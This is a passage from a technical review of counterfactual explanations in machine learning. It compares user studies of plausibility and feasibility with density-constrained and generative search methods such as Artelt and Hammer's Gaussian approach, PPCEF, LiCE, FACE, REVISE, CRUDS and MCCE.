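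Even the direction of the link is uncertain. Liedeker and colleagues treat higher ratings as better. For example, they conclude that people preferred fewer changes for mushrooms because the ratings fell as the number of changes rose. But on the scale they describe, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it.

The published averages suggest that they did not reverse it before averaging. Understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87, while the other four qualities lie between 2.12 and 2.20. If 1 is the best rating, people found the counterfactuals easier to understand than to believe or to be satisfied with. The same pattern appears in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2025), where understandability averaged 4.82 out of 6 and no other quality averaged above 3.89. If 4 is the best rating,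 people found these short tables of changes harder to understand than to believe, which seems unlikely.

If the correlations were calculated from the same numbers as the averages, higher trust scores went with worse ratings, and people judging mushrooms preferred counterfactuals with more changes. Liedeker and colleagues may have reversed the scale before calculating the correlations without reporting it. The published results support a link between the trust score and people's ratings but don't establish its direction.

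All 85 counterfactuals came from Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which already pulls them towards prototypes of the target class. A sample that included counterfactuals far from the target class might have shown a stronger link. With 85 cases, the study would also often have missed a correlation much weaker than 0.3. But when Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible sets of scores in several kinds of statistical model, every kind on average predicted new ratings worse than guessing the mean rating each time.

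One underlying dimension accounted for 74% of the variation in people's ratings of the five qualities, so a person who called a counterfactual plausible was mostly saying that they liked it. A density score has little chance of matching people's sense of plausibility if their ratings barely separate it from general approval.

### What people learn from a realistic counterfactual

People may also want a counterfactual to help them understand the model, and realism can make that harder. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people play a game in which they fed leaves from five plants to a pack of aliens, and a model made the pack grow or shrink depending on the mixture. After every second round, the players saw a counterfactual, a mixture that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such mixture, while the other saw only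 mixtures from the model's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues called plausible.

Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from the plausible ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. Among the 74 players in the analysis, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant. The two groups gave similar ratings for how helpful (3.70 and 3.64) and how usable the feedback was, and they did not differ significantly in how well they could name the plants that mattered.

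Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people may find a counterfactual plausible when it is similar to what they actually did, an idea with a long history in philosophy and psychology. If so, the players would have found the closest counterfactuals more plausible. This is possible, but the survey covered usefulness and understanding, not plausibility.

The way Kuhl and colleagues made their data suggests a simpler explanation. They generated every combination of plants equally often, then trained the model on a small sample. Combinations missing from the sample were therefore as typical as those in it, and the data contained no links between plants for the players to learn. The "plausible" group got counterfactuals that were further from the original input but no more realistic in any sense that matters outside the game. So the experiment measures how much extra distance hinders a learner. It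 does not test the value of realism, whether that means closeness to the data or to the target class.

That drawback is still worth knowing about, because matching the target class usually also moves a counterfactual further from the original input. A counterfactual close to the player's own choice isolates what was wrong with that choice, but if it differs in four plants, the player has to guess which of them mattered.

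A single counterfactual may not teach people much. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with help from a model. Those who also saw an ordinary counterfactual did not do significantly better than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.079), but those who saw a *range* of values for each feature did. No kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the model's estimate for a new house. The study did not vary how realistic the counterfactuals were, so its results concern how useful counterfactuals are rather than which ones people believe.

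### Feasibility and satisfaction

People care a lot about whether they could carry out a suggested change. For the dataset with the high ratings for understandability, Domnich and colleagues wrote 30 short scenarios based on the output of counterfactual algorithms. In one, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education, who works 20 hours a week, must get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. A group of 206 people rated the scenarios for satisfaction and seven other qualities, taking 42 minutes each on average. Feasibility meant that the suggested actions were practical and realistic to carry out, and trust meant believing that the changes would bring about the desired outcome.

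A second paper by Domnich, Veski and colleagues, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), used ratings of the seven qualities to predict satisfaction for the 196 people who passed its quality checks. With the other ratings held fixed, each additional point for feasibility was associated with 0.36 more points for satisfaction. The increase was the same for trust and 0.17 for completeness, the next largest. Together the seven ratings accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five accounted for 58%.

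The study's design partly explains the size of the effect. To measure satisfaction, people rated whether a scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and anyone who thinks a change is impossible will give a low rating. The same people also rated all the qualities together, and their ratings of most qualities rose and fell together, much as they did in the study by Liedeker and colleagues. Domnich and colleagues also deliberately included some infeasible suggestions, such as changing one's age, which makes a strong link between feasibility and satisfaction easier to find. Still, the study shows that people who want to know how to get a different outcome are rarely satisfied with an explanation they consider infeasible.

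The regression doesn't test whether *density* makes a counterfactual seem feasible, because it predicts ratings from other ratings and includes no measure of how close a scenario is to real data, either overall or within the target class. The scenarios could be used to test this, since some changed a feature to a value outside its usual range and others changed two linked features, such as hours studied and average grade, either together or in conflict.

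The linked features were meant to vary consistency. Consistency ratings had a weight of only 0.07 when Domnich and colleagues included feasibility and trust, but 0.32 when they left those two out. This suggests that people who notice that two changes contradict each other probably also doubt that anyone could make them or that they would work.

### One person's limits

Feasibility depends on the person, so the density of a population can't fully capture it. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers pairs of suggestions for a rejected loan applicant. In each pair, one suggestion required the smaller total change, and the other required the smaller change after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it would be to alter. The workers chose the smaller total change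 in about 64% of cases, so the weighted measure predicted their choices worse than chance.

One worker explained that they would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, though most lenders would assume the loan amount is the easiest thing to change. Some workers ranked education as the hardest feature to change, and others their credit score. Several chose a suggestion only because the alternative required a change they had ruled out.

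Choudhury and colleagues then studied 41 people over two days and built a model that used personal weights for the difficulty of each change and personal limits beyond which a change is unacceptable. The model predicted 84% of the participants' choices. Choudhury and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Tominaga and colleagues, in which people's willingness to accept a suggestion was unrelated to how small the change was or how few features it involved.

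We can't conclude anything about plausibility from these results, because Choudhury and colleagues invented their loan applicants by drawing each feature independently. No combination of features was more natural than another, as in the alien game.

It isn't clear whether specialists judge feasibility differently from other people. Domnich and colleagues grouped raters by their rating patterns and found that the groups differed in medical background (p = 0.016) and machine learning experience (p = 0.030). But they tested six background characteristics, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

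### How far the claim holds

The best evidence that people find these counterfactuals plausible comes from a narrow task, judging whether a described house could be real. Using a density estimate made a modest difference in that task for one group of students. This result supports screening out strange combinations of features, for which closeness to the data in general is enough. For explaining a recommendation or teaching someone how a model behaves, the evidence so far favours counterfactuals that change few features and stay close to the original input.

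Nobody has shown that people find a counterfactual more plausible *because* it matches the target class. The students' drawings make this likely for images, where anyone can picture a typical 5, but it is much less obvious for loans, where few applicants can picture a typical approved application.

The evidence that density makes counterfactuals seem more feasible is weaker still. People value feasibility, and in one comparison they rated density-guided counterfactuals as more feasible, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of density on that judgement. The respondents who judged their own data were looking at cash-back offers, where little was at stake. The missing experiment would show people whom a lender had refused two counterfactuals with the same number of changes, distance and overall density, only one of which is typical of borrowers who repaid. Participants would then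 judge separately whether such a person could exist, whether that person would get the loan, and whether they could become that person themselves.

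## Searching under a density constraint

Artelt and Hammer's definition of a δ-plausible counterfactual can also be used as a search procedure. The procedure fits a density estimate to the recorded members of the target class, sets a threshold $\delta$, and finds the point nearest to the factual among the valid points with estimated density above $\delta$. The type of density estimate largely determines how hard the search is, and the threshold determines how far the counterfactual is from the factual.

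### Estimating the density

A *kernel density estimate* places a small, smooth bump on every recorded case and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a recorded case, $k$ is the shape of the bump (usually a bell curve) and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The estimate assumes nothing about the overall shape of the class, but it can have as many peaks as there are cases, so a search that moves in small steps may get stuck at a poor solution. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) points out that kernel estimates also work poorly with many features. With each added feature, the recorded cases lie further apart and the bumps cover less of the space between them.

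A *Gaussian mixture* describes the class as a handful of bell-shaped clouds:

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Cloud $j$ has a weight $\pi_j$, a centre $\mu_j$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A cloud fitted to borrowers who repaid would be tilted, because older people have usually worked longer. An eighteen-year-old with ten years of work would lie far from its long axis and get a very low density.

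Even a mixture is awkward to search. The points above the threshold may form separate regions or a dumbbell shape, and it isn't easy to check whether a better answer lies in another region. Solvers can find the best answer quickly and reliably if the problem is *convex*, meaning that the distance function is bowl-shaped and a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the allowed region.

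### One ellipsoid at a time

Artelt and Hammer make the problem convex by replacing the mixture with its largest component at each point:

$$\hat p_{\max}(x) = \max_j \; \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

The largest of $m$ positive terms is at most their sum and at least $1/m$ of it. Any point that passes the threshold under the approximation therefore also passes under the full mixture. The approximation may wrongly reject a point, but only one whose density under the mixture is less than $m$ times the threshold.

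A point now passes if a single component reaches $\delta$ there. Taking logarithms turns this condition into

$$(x' - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1} (x' - \mu_j) \;\le\; 2\log \pi_j - d\log 2\pi - \log\det\Sigma_j - 2\log\delta$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The left side is the squared distance from the cloud's centre, adjusted for the cloud's spread and tilt, and the right side is a constant. The allowed points therefore fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two features, and both shapes are convex.

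Nobody knows in advance which ellipsoid contains the nearest valid point, so the method solves one problem for each component and keeps the closest answer. Each problem is convex only if the requirement that the model predict the target class is convex too. This is true for linear models such as logistic regression, and a decision tree can be split into boxes, each of which is convex. It isn't true for neural networks, which Artelt and Hammer left to future work. On their datasets, the density constraint raised the computing time from about 30 to 70 milliseconds per case.

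### The price of the threshold

Suppose that a model uses one score, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes. The mean is 0 in the factual's class and 4 in the target class, and the classes are equally common, so the best boundary is at 2. For someone with a score of 0, the nearest acceptable counterfactual depends on the threshold as follows:

| Required density | Nearest acceptable score |
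|---|---|
| None (any valid point) | 2.00 |
| The density that 95% of target cases exceed | 2.04 |
| The density that 75% of target cases exceed | 2.85 |
| The median density of target cases | 3.33 |

The 95% threshold adds almost no distance to the person's move because it excludes only the far tails of the target class. With the median threshold, the person has to move two-thirds further than in the plain search. The median is also a strange standard for realism, since half of the real members of the target class fail it by definition. Nevertheless, Artelt and Hammer used it, and both Wielopolski and colleagues and Kostrzewa and colleagues followed them.

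Artelt and Hammer measured the price on five datasets. They gave each test case a random target class and computed one counterfactual with the constraint and one without it. These are their median results for softmax regression, a linear classifier that can handle several classes:

| Dataset | Log-density, plain | Log-density, constrained | Distance, plain | Distance, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
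| Iris | −34.55 | −0.75 | 1.80 | 4.06 |
| Digits | −164.03 | −112.40 | 36.74 | 110.10 |
| Wine | −82.31 | −37.58 | 5.19 | 49.59 |
| Breast cancer | −46.52 | −27.0 | 33.26 | 81.47 |
| House prices | −39.51 | −38.12 | 5.0 | 9.54 |

The distances are comparable only within a row, because the features have different units. Density rose on every dataset, and Artelt and Hammer scored it with a kernel estimate instead of the mixture they had used for the constraint, so the gain was not limited to the estimate that constrained the search. The increase in distance varied a great deal. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, density rose enormously while the distance a little more than doubled. On Wine, the distance grew almost tenfold. The trade-off was worst on house prices, where the distance nearly doubled for a density only about four times as high.

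The difference was larger for decision trees. On breast cancer and house prices, the plain search moved a median distance of 0.01, enough to cross one of the tree's cut-offs, while the constrained search moved 22.27 and 14.92 respectively.

Some of this extra distance may come from features that don't affect the decision. The example above could include a second score that the model ignores and that is normally distributed around 0 in both classes. The plain search moves a person from (0, 2) to (2, 2). With the median threshold, the nearest acceptable point by straight-line distance is about (2.95, 0.53). The person's second score has to move closer to the average, even though the model doesn't use it, because unusual values have a low density.

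The obvious remedy is a lower threshold. *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) uses the density that 75% of the training cases exceed. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, its counterfactuals lay at an average distance of 0.30, compared with 0.34 for a closely related method with the median threshold and 0.16 for the Wachter search. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, its counterfactuals were farther away than the related method's (0.47 compared with 0.42). The two methods differ in how they weight their penalties as well as in their thresholds.

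Tan and colleagues warn that too high a density threshold can make the counterfactual impossible to reach. They estimate density by training a classifier to distinguish members of each class from uniformly distributed noise. The classifier's score for a class minus its score for noise equals the logarithm of that class's density, plus a constant. The proportion of noise in the training data acts as the threshold, and more noise makes it stricter.

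### Normalising flows for irregular classes

A few bell-shaped clouds are a poor description of a class with an irregular shape or dozens of features. Wielopolski and colleagues therefore use a *normalising flow* in their method, PPCEF. A flow starts from a bell curve, whose density has a simple formula, and applies a chain of learned, reversible transformations until the output resembles the data. To find the density of a real case $x$, one runs the chain backwards to the point $z$ it came from and corrects for how much each transformation $f_k$ stretches space there:

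$$\log p(x \mid y^+) = \log p(z) - \sum_k \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ is the input to $f_k$. If the only transformation doubled the value of a single feature, the cases would spread over twice the length, so their density would halve. The formula corrects for this change in density.

The region above a flow's threshold is not convex, so PPCEF replaces both requirements with penalties:

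$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') + \lambda\Big[\max\big(0.5+\epsilon - P(y^+ \mid x'),\,0\big) + \max\big(\delta - p(x' \mid y^+),\,0\big)\Big]$$

$P$ is the model's predicted probability of the target class and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. Each penalty drops to zero once the counterfactual meets the corresponding requirement, so only distance matters when all the requirements are met. Wielopolski and colleagues also tried cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, as the validity penalty. Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence rises, and using it on the Moons dataset roughly doubled the distance, from 0.45 to 0.89.

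The method needs only gradients, so it works with neural networks, but it doesn't guarantee finding the nearest point. Its counterfactuals can also fail to meet the requirements if $\lambda$ is too small. On Moons, 46% of the counterfactuals were valid with $\lambda = 1$, while with $\lambda = 100$ all were valid and above the density threshold.

Wielopolski and colleagues compared PPCEF with Artelt and Hammer's method on seven numerical datasets, using logistic regression as the model. On each dataset, at least 99% of PPCEF's counterfactuals reached the median density, compared with at most 40% of those from the older method. Artelt and Hammer's method produced no counterfactuals on HELOC, which has 23 features.

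These pass rates exaggerate the difference, because Wielopolski and colleagues judged both methods by the flow that PPCEF had optimised. Artelt and Hammer's search tends to stop exactly at the threshold of its own mixture, so a slight disagreement between the two density estimates can make a counterfactual fail. On Blobs, a synthetic dataset of clusters, none of the older method's counterfactuals passed, and their average log-density was 6.5 lower than PPCEF's, which corresponds to a density more than 600 times lower. This is hard to explain, because a Gaussian mixture should suit clusters. The comparison may have used a looser constraint than Artelt and Hammer did.

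PPCEF still does better on an independent measure, the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal. The factor averaged 1.01 for PPCEF and 1.33 for the older method on Wine, and 1.12 and 1.69 on Digits. However, PPCEF's counterfactuals were between 1.4 and 2.5 times as far from the factual as the older method's, by Manhattan distance. PPCEF was much faster on Digits, taking 9 seconds for the whole test set compared with 238. For a neural network trained on HELOC, 92% of PPCEF's counterfactuals were valid and all of them reached the density threshold.

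In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets under identical conditions. PPCEF combined nearly perfect validity with high density, while Artelt and Hammer's method varied the most in validity. No method was best on every measure. These results are useful confirmation but not independent, because two members of the team also developed PPCEF, and the benchmark scores density with the same kind of flow that PPCEF uses.

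Flows need continuous numbers, which is a problem for categorical features such as type of employment. The benchmark's software handles these features by *dequantisation*, which turns category codes into continuous values. The simplest version adds random noise, so that category 2 becomes a number between 2 and 3, and rounds down afterwards to recover the category.

### Sum-product networks for mixed features

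A *sum-product network* handles categorical features directly. It combines simple distributions over single features, such as a histogram for income or a table of frequencies for employment type, into a distribution over all the features. Product nodes multiply distributions over different features, treating them as independent, and sum nodes take weighted averages of the results.

Suppose a sum node divides borrowers into two equal groups. In one group, 90% are under 25 and nobody has worked for ten years. In the other, nobody is under 25 and 80% have worked for ten years. The network treats age and work as independent within each group, so it multiplies 0.9 by 0 in the first and 0 by 0.8 in the second, and borrowers under 25 with ten years of work get a probability of zero. Across the whole class, 45% of borrowers are under 25 and 40% have worked for ten years, so if the network had assumed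 independence there, the probability would have been 0.45 times 0.4, or 18%.

Němeček and colleagues turned such a network into constraints for *mixed-integer optimisation*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each category gets a variable that is 0 or 1. On a logarithmic scale the products become sums, which mixed-integer solvers handle easily. At each sum node, Němeček and colleagues kept only the largest term, the same approximation Artelt and Hammer used. On the worst of their three datasets, the resulting error in the log-likelihood averaged 0.53, about 3% of the log-likelihood's value.

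Their formulation also covers neural networks with ReLU activation, and it can limit which features may change. If the solver finishes, its answer is provably the best for the approximated density. They allowed it two minutes per case. Because they included the class label when training the network, they measured something close to the joint density.

The LiCE method has two versions, and comparing them shows the effect of a strict likelihood threshold. One version requires counterfactuals to have at least the median likelihood, while the other sets no minimum and instead rewards likelihood during the search. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, the median version found a counterfactual within the time limit in only 60% of cases, while the other version found one in every case. The median version's counterfactuals were nearly twice as far from the factual on average (11.0 against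 5.9) and changed an average of 4.4 features instead of 2.6. The averages cover different sets of borrowers, so the ratio is approximate. On the German credit data, both versions succeeded in 99.4% of cases and had the same average distance.

A sum-product network can also be the classifier. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Shao and Kersting, 2022) trains one sub-network per class and classifies with Bayes' rule. Its method takes one gradient step towards the target class and another towards higher overall density. This is quick, but it doesn't enforce a density threshold, and the second step can move the case back into its original class.

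### A route through real cases

All of these searches return a destination. FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, also returns a route. It treats each recorded case as a node in a network and connects cases that are close together. Travelling between cases $x_i$ and $x_j$ costs

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $\hat p$ is a density between 0 and 1, taken at the midpoint. A step through a region with a density of 0.5 costs 0.69 per unit of distance, and a step through a region with a density of 0.01 costs 4.6. A long detour through well-populated territory can therefore be cheaper than a short cut across a gap.

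The user sets a minimum for the model's confidence and another for density, and every recorded case that meets both is a possible destination. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest path through the network of cases from the factual to one of these destinations. Density is measured over all the data, so only the confidence requirement steers the search towards clear members of the target class. A further rule can delete forbidden connections, such as those that lower a person's age.

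For the 18-year-old applicant who has never worked, a good route would pass through a 19-year-old with one year of work, a 20-year-old with two, and so on, ending at a 26-year-old with eight, whom the bank's model approves. Such a route is much closer to advice than the end point alone.

But FACE assumes that a person can move from one recorded case to its neighbour, even though the two cases are different people and perhaps no one has ever made that change. Another route for the same applicant goes from an 18-year-old with one year of work to an 18-year-old with two, then a 19-year-old with three, and ends at a 24-year-old with eight. Everyone along it could be a real customer, each step is small, and age never falls. The applicant still can't take the first step, because gaining another year of work takes a year, and they would then be 19. FACE would exclude this route only if someone specified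 a rule linking age to years of work.

The result also depends on which cases count as close. On an artificial dataset with two features, Poyiadzi and colleagues showed that FACE found no route when the maximum step was short, a good route when it was longer, and a bad one when it was longer still. Their only other test was on handwritten digits, where FACE turned a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate zeros. They left realistic data to future work.

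Němeček and colleagues did try FACE on such data. On the German credit data, its counterfactuals changed about seven features on average, against 2.3 for LiCE. This is to be expected from a method that can only return recorded cases, because another person rarely matches the applicant on nearly every feature. One of the two versions of FACE also gave a valid answer for only 28.2% of cases, but that figure is weak evidence against it. Two unrelated methods had exactly the same rate, which suggests that the software for all three may have generated counterfactuals in one direction only.

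### Choosing an approach

| Approach | Features | Models | Amount of data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Gaussian component | Few, numerical | Linear models, decision trees | Small samples, if features are few | Nearest point under the approximated density |
| Normalising flow with penalties | Many, numerical; categories after dequantisation | Any with gradients | Larger samples | None |
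| Sum-product network with mixed-integer search | Mixed | Those that linear constraints can express, including ReLU networks | Search time depends on the network's size, not the number of cases | Best answer, if the solver finishes |
| FACE | Any with a suitable distance | Any | Enough cases to leave no gaps | A recorded case and the cheapest route to it |

Small samples limit even the simplest of these estimates. One Gaussian component for $d$ features needs $d(d+3)/2$ numbers for its centre and covariance. Wine has 13 features, so a component needs 104 numbers. With a quarter of the 178 wines held back for testing, each class has only 36 to 53 training cases. Artelt and Hammer first reduced the 13 features to eight combinations that keep most of the variation, so a component needs 44 numbers, but the density constraint no longer restricts changes in the discarded directions.

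A lender whose features include employment type and postcode would do best to start with a sum-product network, provided the solver can handle the lender's model. If the model is a large neural network, a flow is more practical, but the lender should check each counterfactual afterwards because the penalties don't ensure that it is valid or lies in a dense region. FACE makes sense where records are plentiful and someone can specify which steps are possible. The guarantees in the table all depend on the density estimate or the records behind them. A solver can therefore find the provably nearest point above a density threshold and still return an unrealistic case if the fitted density is wrong there.

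## Generating counterfactuals from a learned model of the data

A density constraint lets a search consider any case and then rejects the unrealistic ones. The alternative is to search only among cases produced by a *generative model*, which learns from recorded cases how to produce new ones like them. A generative model that has learned how age relates to work experience shouldn't produce an eighteen-year-old with ten years of full-time work, so nobody has to choose a threshold to exclude such a case.

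### Autoencoders

An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a case into a short list of numbers, its *latent code*, and the decoder rebuilds an approximate copy of the case from that code. Because the code is shorter than the case, the networks have to use the links between features. In the loan example, the decoder could estimate both age and years of work from a single number for how far someone is into their working life.

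An ordinary autoencoder can leave gaps between the codes of real cases, and a code from one of these gaps may decode to nonsense. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is meant to close the gaps. Its encoder turns each case $x$ into a small cloud of codes, $q(z \mid x)$, and training pushes the clouds together until they fill a single bell curve, $p(z)$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

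The first term is higher when the model reconstructs the input more accurately. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the normal prior. The first term minus the second never exceeds $\log p(x)$, so maximizing this difference raises a lower bound on the log density the model assigns to the recorded cases.

Decoders tend to produce blurred outputs because most are trained to minimise squared error. When one code represents several different cases, their average gives the least squared error. For example, if half of the borrowers near a code have no mortgage and half owe £200,000, the decoder will give that code a mortgage of £100,000, which may be true of none of them.

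### Searching among the codes

REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, runs the Wachter search on codes instead of features:

$$\min_{z} \; \ell\big(f(g(z)),\, y^+\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, g(z)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the decoder and $\ell$ is a penalty for missing the target class. The search starts at the factual's code, follows the gradient, and stops once the model's probability for the target class exceeds one half. The method needs a model with gradients, which rules out random forests. Its result depends on the decoder as well as on the model being explained.

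C-CHVAE, by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), needs only the model's predictions. Its VAE is conditional, meaning its networks take the features a person can't change, such as age, as extra input. Those features stay fixed throughout. The method draws random codes close to the factual's code, decodes them, and runs the model on each result. If none is valid, it draws again from slightly further out.

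Both methods change almost every feature. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) compared several generators on four datasets. On FICO (the HELOC data), C-CHVAE changed an average of 21.99 of the 22 changeable features, and REVISE changed 21.71. This is expected, because a decoder rebuilds every feature and rarely reproduces any number exactly. Many of the changes are tiny, but an applicant reading the explanation can't easily tell which ones matter.

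Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype guidance avoids this by using the autoencoder only as a guide. The search still moves the features directly, with two terms added to the usual penalties:

$$\gamma\,\lVert x' - g(e(x'))\rVert^2 + \theta\,\lVert e(x') - \text{proto}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error made when the encoder $e$ and decoder $g$ compress and rebuild the candidate, which tends to be large for a case unlike the training data. Used alone, this term produced the "3" described earlier, which still looked like a 5. The second term pulls the candidate's code towards a prototype, the average code of the few members of the target class whose codes are nearest the factual's. If there is no encoder, a nearby real case can serve as the prototype. Since the final answer isn't a decoder's output, features that don't need to change can keep their exact values. But both terms are only penalties,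 so the result can still be unrealistic if the weights are wrong.

### Where latent search goes wrong

REVISE can produce unrealistic results even when its VAE is not badly trained. In *CRUDS*, Downs, Chu and colleagues (2020) built small artificial datasets and gave the VAE the true parameters of the process that generated each one. The search still failed in three ways.

In one dataset, the two classes form separate clumps, and the model's boundary lies in the gap between them. Points in the gap are very rare, but a VAE's codes are continuous, so some codes must decode to points there. REVISE stops as soon as the prediction flips, which happens in the gap. The resulting counterfactual is therefore very unlikely, even though it lies on the manifold, which includes every case the decoder can produce.

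In another, the boundary bends close to the factual where there is little data. REVISE crosses it there and never gets near the region where the target class is common. The cause is much the same. The search looks for the boundary, which needn't be near any typical case.

The last failure is that the search finds nothing. The cases lie along nine-tenths of a circle, with the target class at one end of the arc. For someone near the other end, the target class is just across the gap. Each step towards the gap raises the predicted probability of the target class, until the arc ends and the search gets stuck. To reach the target class, the search would have to go the long way round the arc, and its first steps would lower that probability. Starting from several codes might help, as it did for Wachter and colleagues in the original search.

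These are toy examples, but real data show signs of the same problem. In the comparison by Redelmeier and colleagues, REVISE found no counterfactual for 28 of 200 people in the German credit data and 74 of 1,000 in FICO, although some of those searches may have run out of steps. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, Downs and colleagues found that the model gave REVISE's counterfactuals an average probability of 0.52, barely above the decision threshold. That fits REVISE's low confidence scores in the study where students edited digits.

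### Separating what bears on the class

Downs and colleagues' remedy, CRUDS, splits the code into two parts. One part, $w$, follows a different bell curve for each class, while the other, $z$, follows the same bell curve for all classes. Training penalises any information about the class in $z$. For handwritten digits, $w$ should ideally capture which digit it is, and $z$ the slant and thickness of the pen strokes.

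To make a counterfactual, CRUDS keeps the factual's $z$, draws a new $w$ from the target class's bell curve, and decodes both together. It doesn't follow a gradient towards the boundary, so it can't get stuck on the way or stop just past the boundary. It repeats the draw many times, discards any result that breaks a known rule (such as by lowering age), and summarises the rest as a short list of options. It learns from recorded outcomes and doesn't use the model being explained, so someone has to check validity afterwards.

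On the credit-card data, all the counterfactuals from CRUDS and REVISE were valid. Downs and colleagues scored how well the counterfactuals obeyed rules such as "the largest bill of the past six months is at least as large as the latest one". CRUDS scored 1.00 and REVISE 0.69, but those from CRUDS were almost three times as far from the factual (4.03 against 1.41).

The effect of splitting the code is clearer in a variant that keeps the split but moves $w$ gradually and stops at the boundary, as REVISE does. This variant scored 0.82 at a distance of 1.28, so the split improved realism and slightly shortened the move. The rest of the gain, and all of the extra distance, came from drawing typical members of the class and perhaps from discarding candidates that broke the rules.

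Downs and colleagues also report a case where CRUDS fails. They simulated loan applicants whose credit score affects the decision but is missing from the data. People with high scores tend to have less in savings, so approved applicants seem to save less, although savings help an application. A generator that reproduces the data well will also reproduce such misleading correlations. For an applicant who earned $60,000 and was $1,446 in debt, CRUDS proposed an income of $104,435 and a debt of $17,155.

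Redelmeier and colleagues got much worse results from CRUDS. For a 20-year-old in the Adult census data, it returned a person of the same age working 79 hours a week with an education level of 21, on a scale that ends at 16. For the same person, CLUE, another method based on a VAE, returned an eleven-year-old with a negative capital loss. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Downs and colleagues that CRUDS stays within the observed distribution. Training may explain part of the difference. Redelmeier and colleagues used the default settings of a benchmarking package, which trained the CRUDS network for five passes through the data, whereas Downs and colleagues used between 200 and 1,000 passes on smaller datasets. A lender who uses such a method with its default settings may well get similarly unrealistic counterfactuals.

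### Sampling with the decision included

MCCE, the method that Redelmeier and colleagues propose, does without codes and gradients. It builds a case one feature at a time, using a decision tree for each feature:

$$p(x^m \mid x^f, y') = \prod_{i} p\big(x^m_i \mid x^f, y', x^m_1, \dots, x^m_{i-1}\big)$$

Here $x^f$ are the fixed features, $x^m$ are the changeable ones, and $y'$ indicates whether the model approves the case. To generate a candidate, MCCE copies the applicant's fixed features and sets $y'$ to "approved". It then follows the tree for the first changeable feature down to a leaf and takes that feature's value from a random training case there. It repeats this for each remaining changeable feature, with each tree also using the values already drawn. After generating 1,000 candidates, MCCE removes the invalid ones, keeps those that change the fewest features, and returns the one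 nearest to the applicant.

Every value in an MCCE counterfactual comes from a real record, so negative losses and eleven-year-old workers can't appear unless the data contain them. On Adult, MCCE changed 2.7 features on average, against 5.5 for REVISE and 7.8 for C-CHVAE. It took 15 seconds for 1,000 people, while REVISE took over two hours. The comparison of changed features somewhat favors MCCE, because MCCE picks the sparsest of its many candidates and the other methods don't select for sparsity.

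Redelmeier and colleagues believe that they were the first to include the decision among the things the generator learns. They measured the gain by running MCCE on the same 1,000 people with and without it:

| Draws per person | People with a valid counterfactual, decision included | The same, decision left out | Features changed, decision included | The same, decision left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
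| 10 | 999 | 633 | 3.98 | 4.66 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 837 | 3.39 | 4.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 974 | 2.70 | 3.19 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.51 | 2.78 |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.39 | 2.45 |

With the decision included, 86% of the draws were unique and valid, compared with about 25% without it. The lower figure is close to the share of high earners in the data, 24%, which is roughly what a generator that ignores the decision should produce. The gain should therefore be larger when the target class is rarer. In Give Me Some Credit, where 93% of borrowers belong to the target class, including the decision could save few draws. Including it mainly improves efficiency, since the filter removes invalid candidates either way and the difference in sparsity nearly vanishes with enough draws.

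The trees can still produce unrealistic combinations of features. Suppose the bank from the first section uses MCCE with age fixed, and our 18-year-old applies. MCCE has to sample the years of work of an approved 18-year-old, but no such person exists. If the tree splits on the decision first, it sends her to the leaf with the youngest approved borrowers, where MCCE may draw the ten years of a 26-year-old. The model approves an 18-year-old with ten years of work, so this impossible candidate passes the filter. If the tree splits on age first, MCCE draws from other teenagers and every candidate is invalid. The second outcome is much better, because the bank at least learns that no realistic counterfactual exists with her age fixed.

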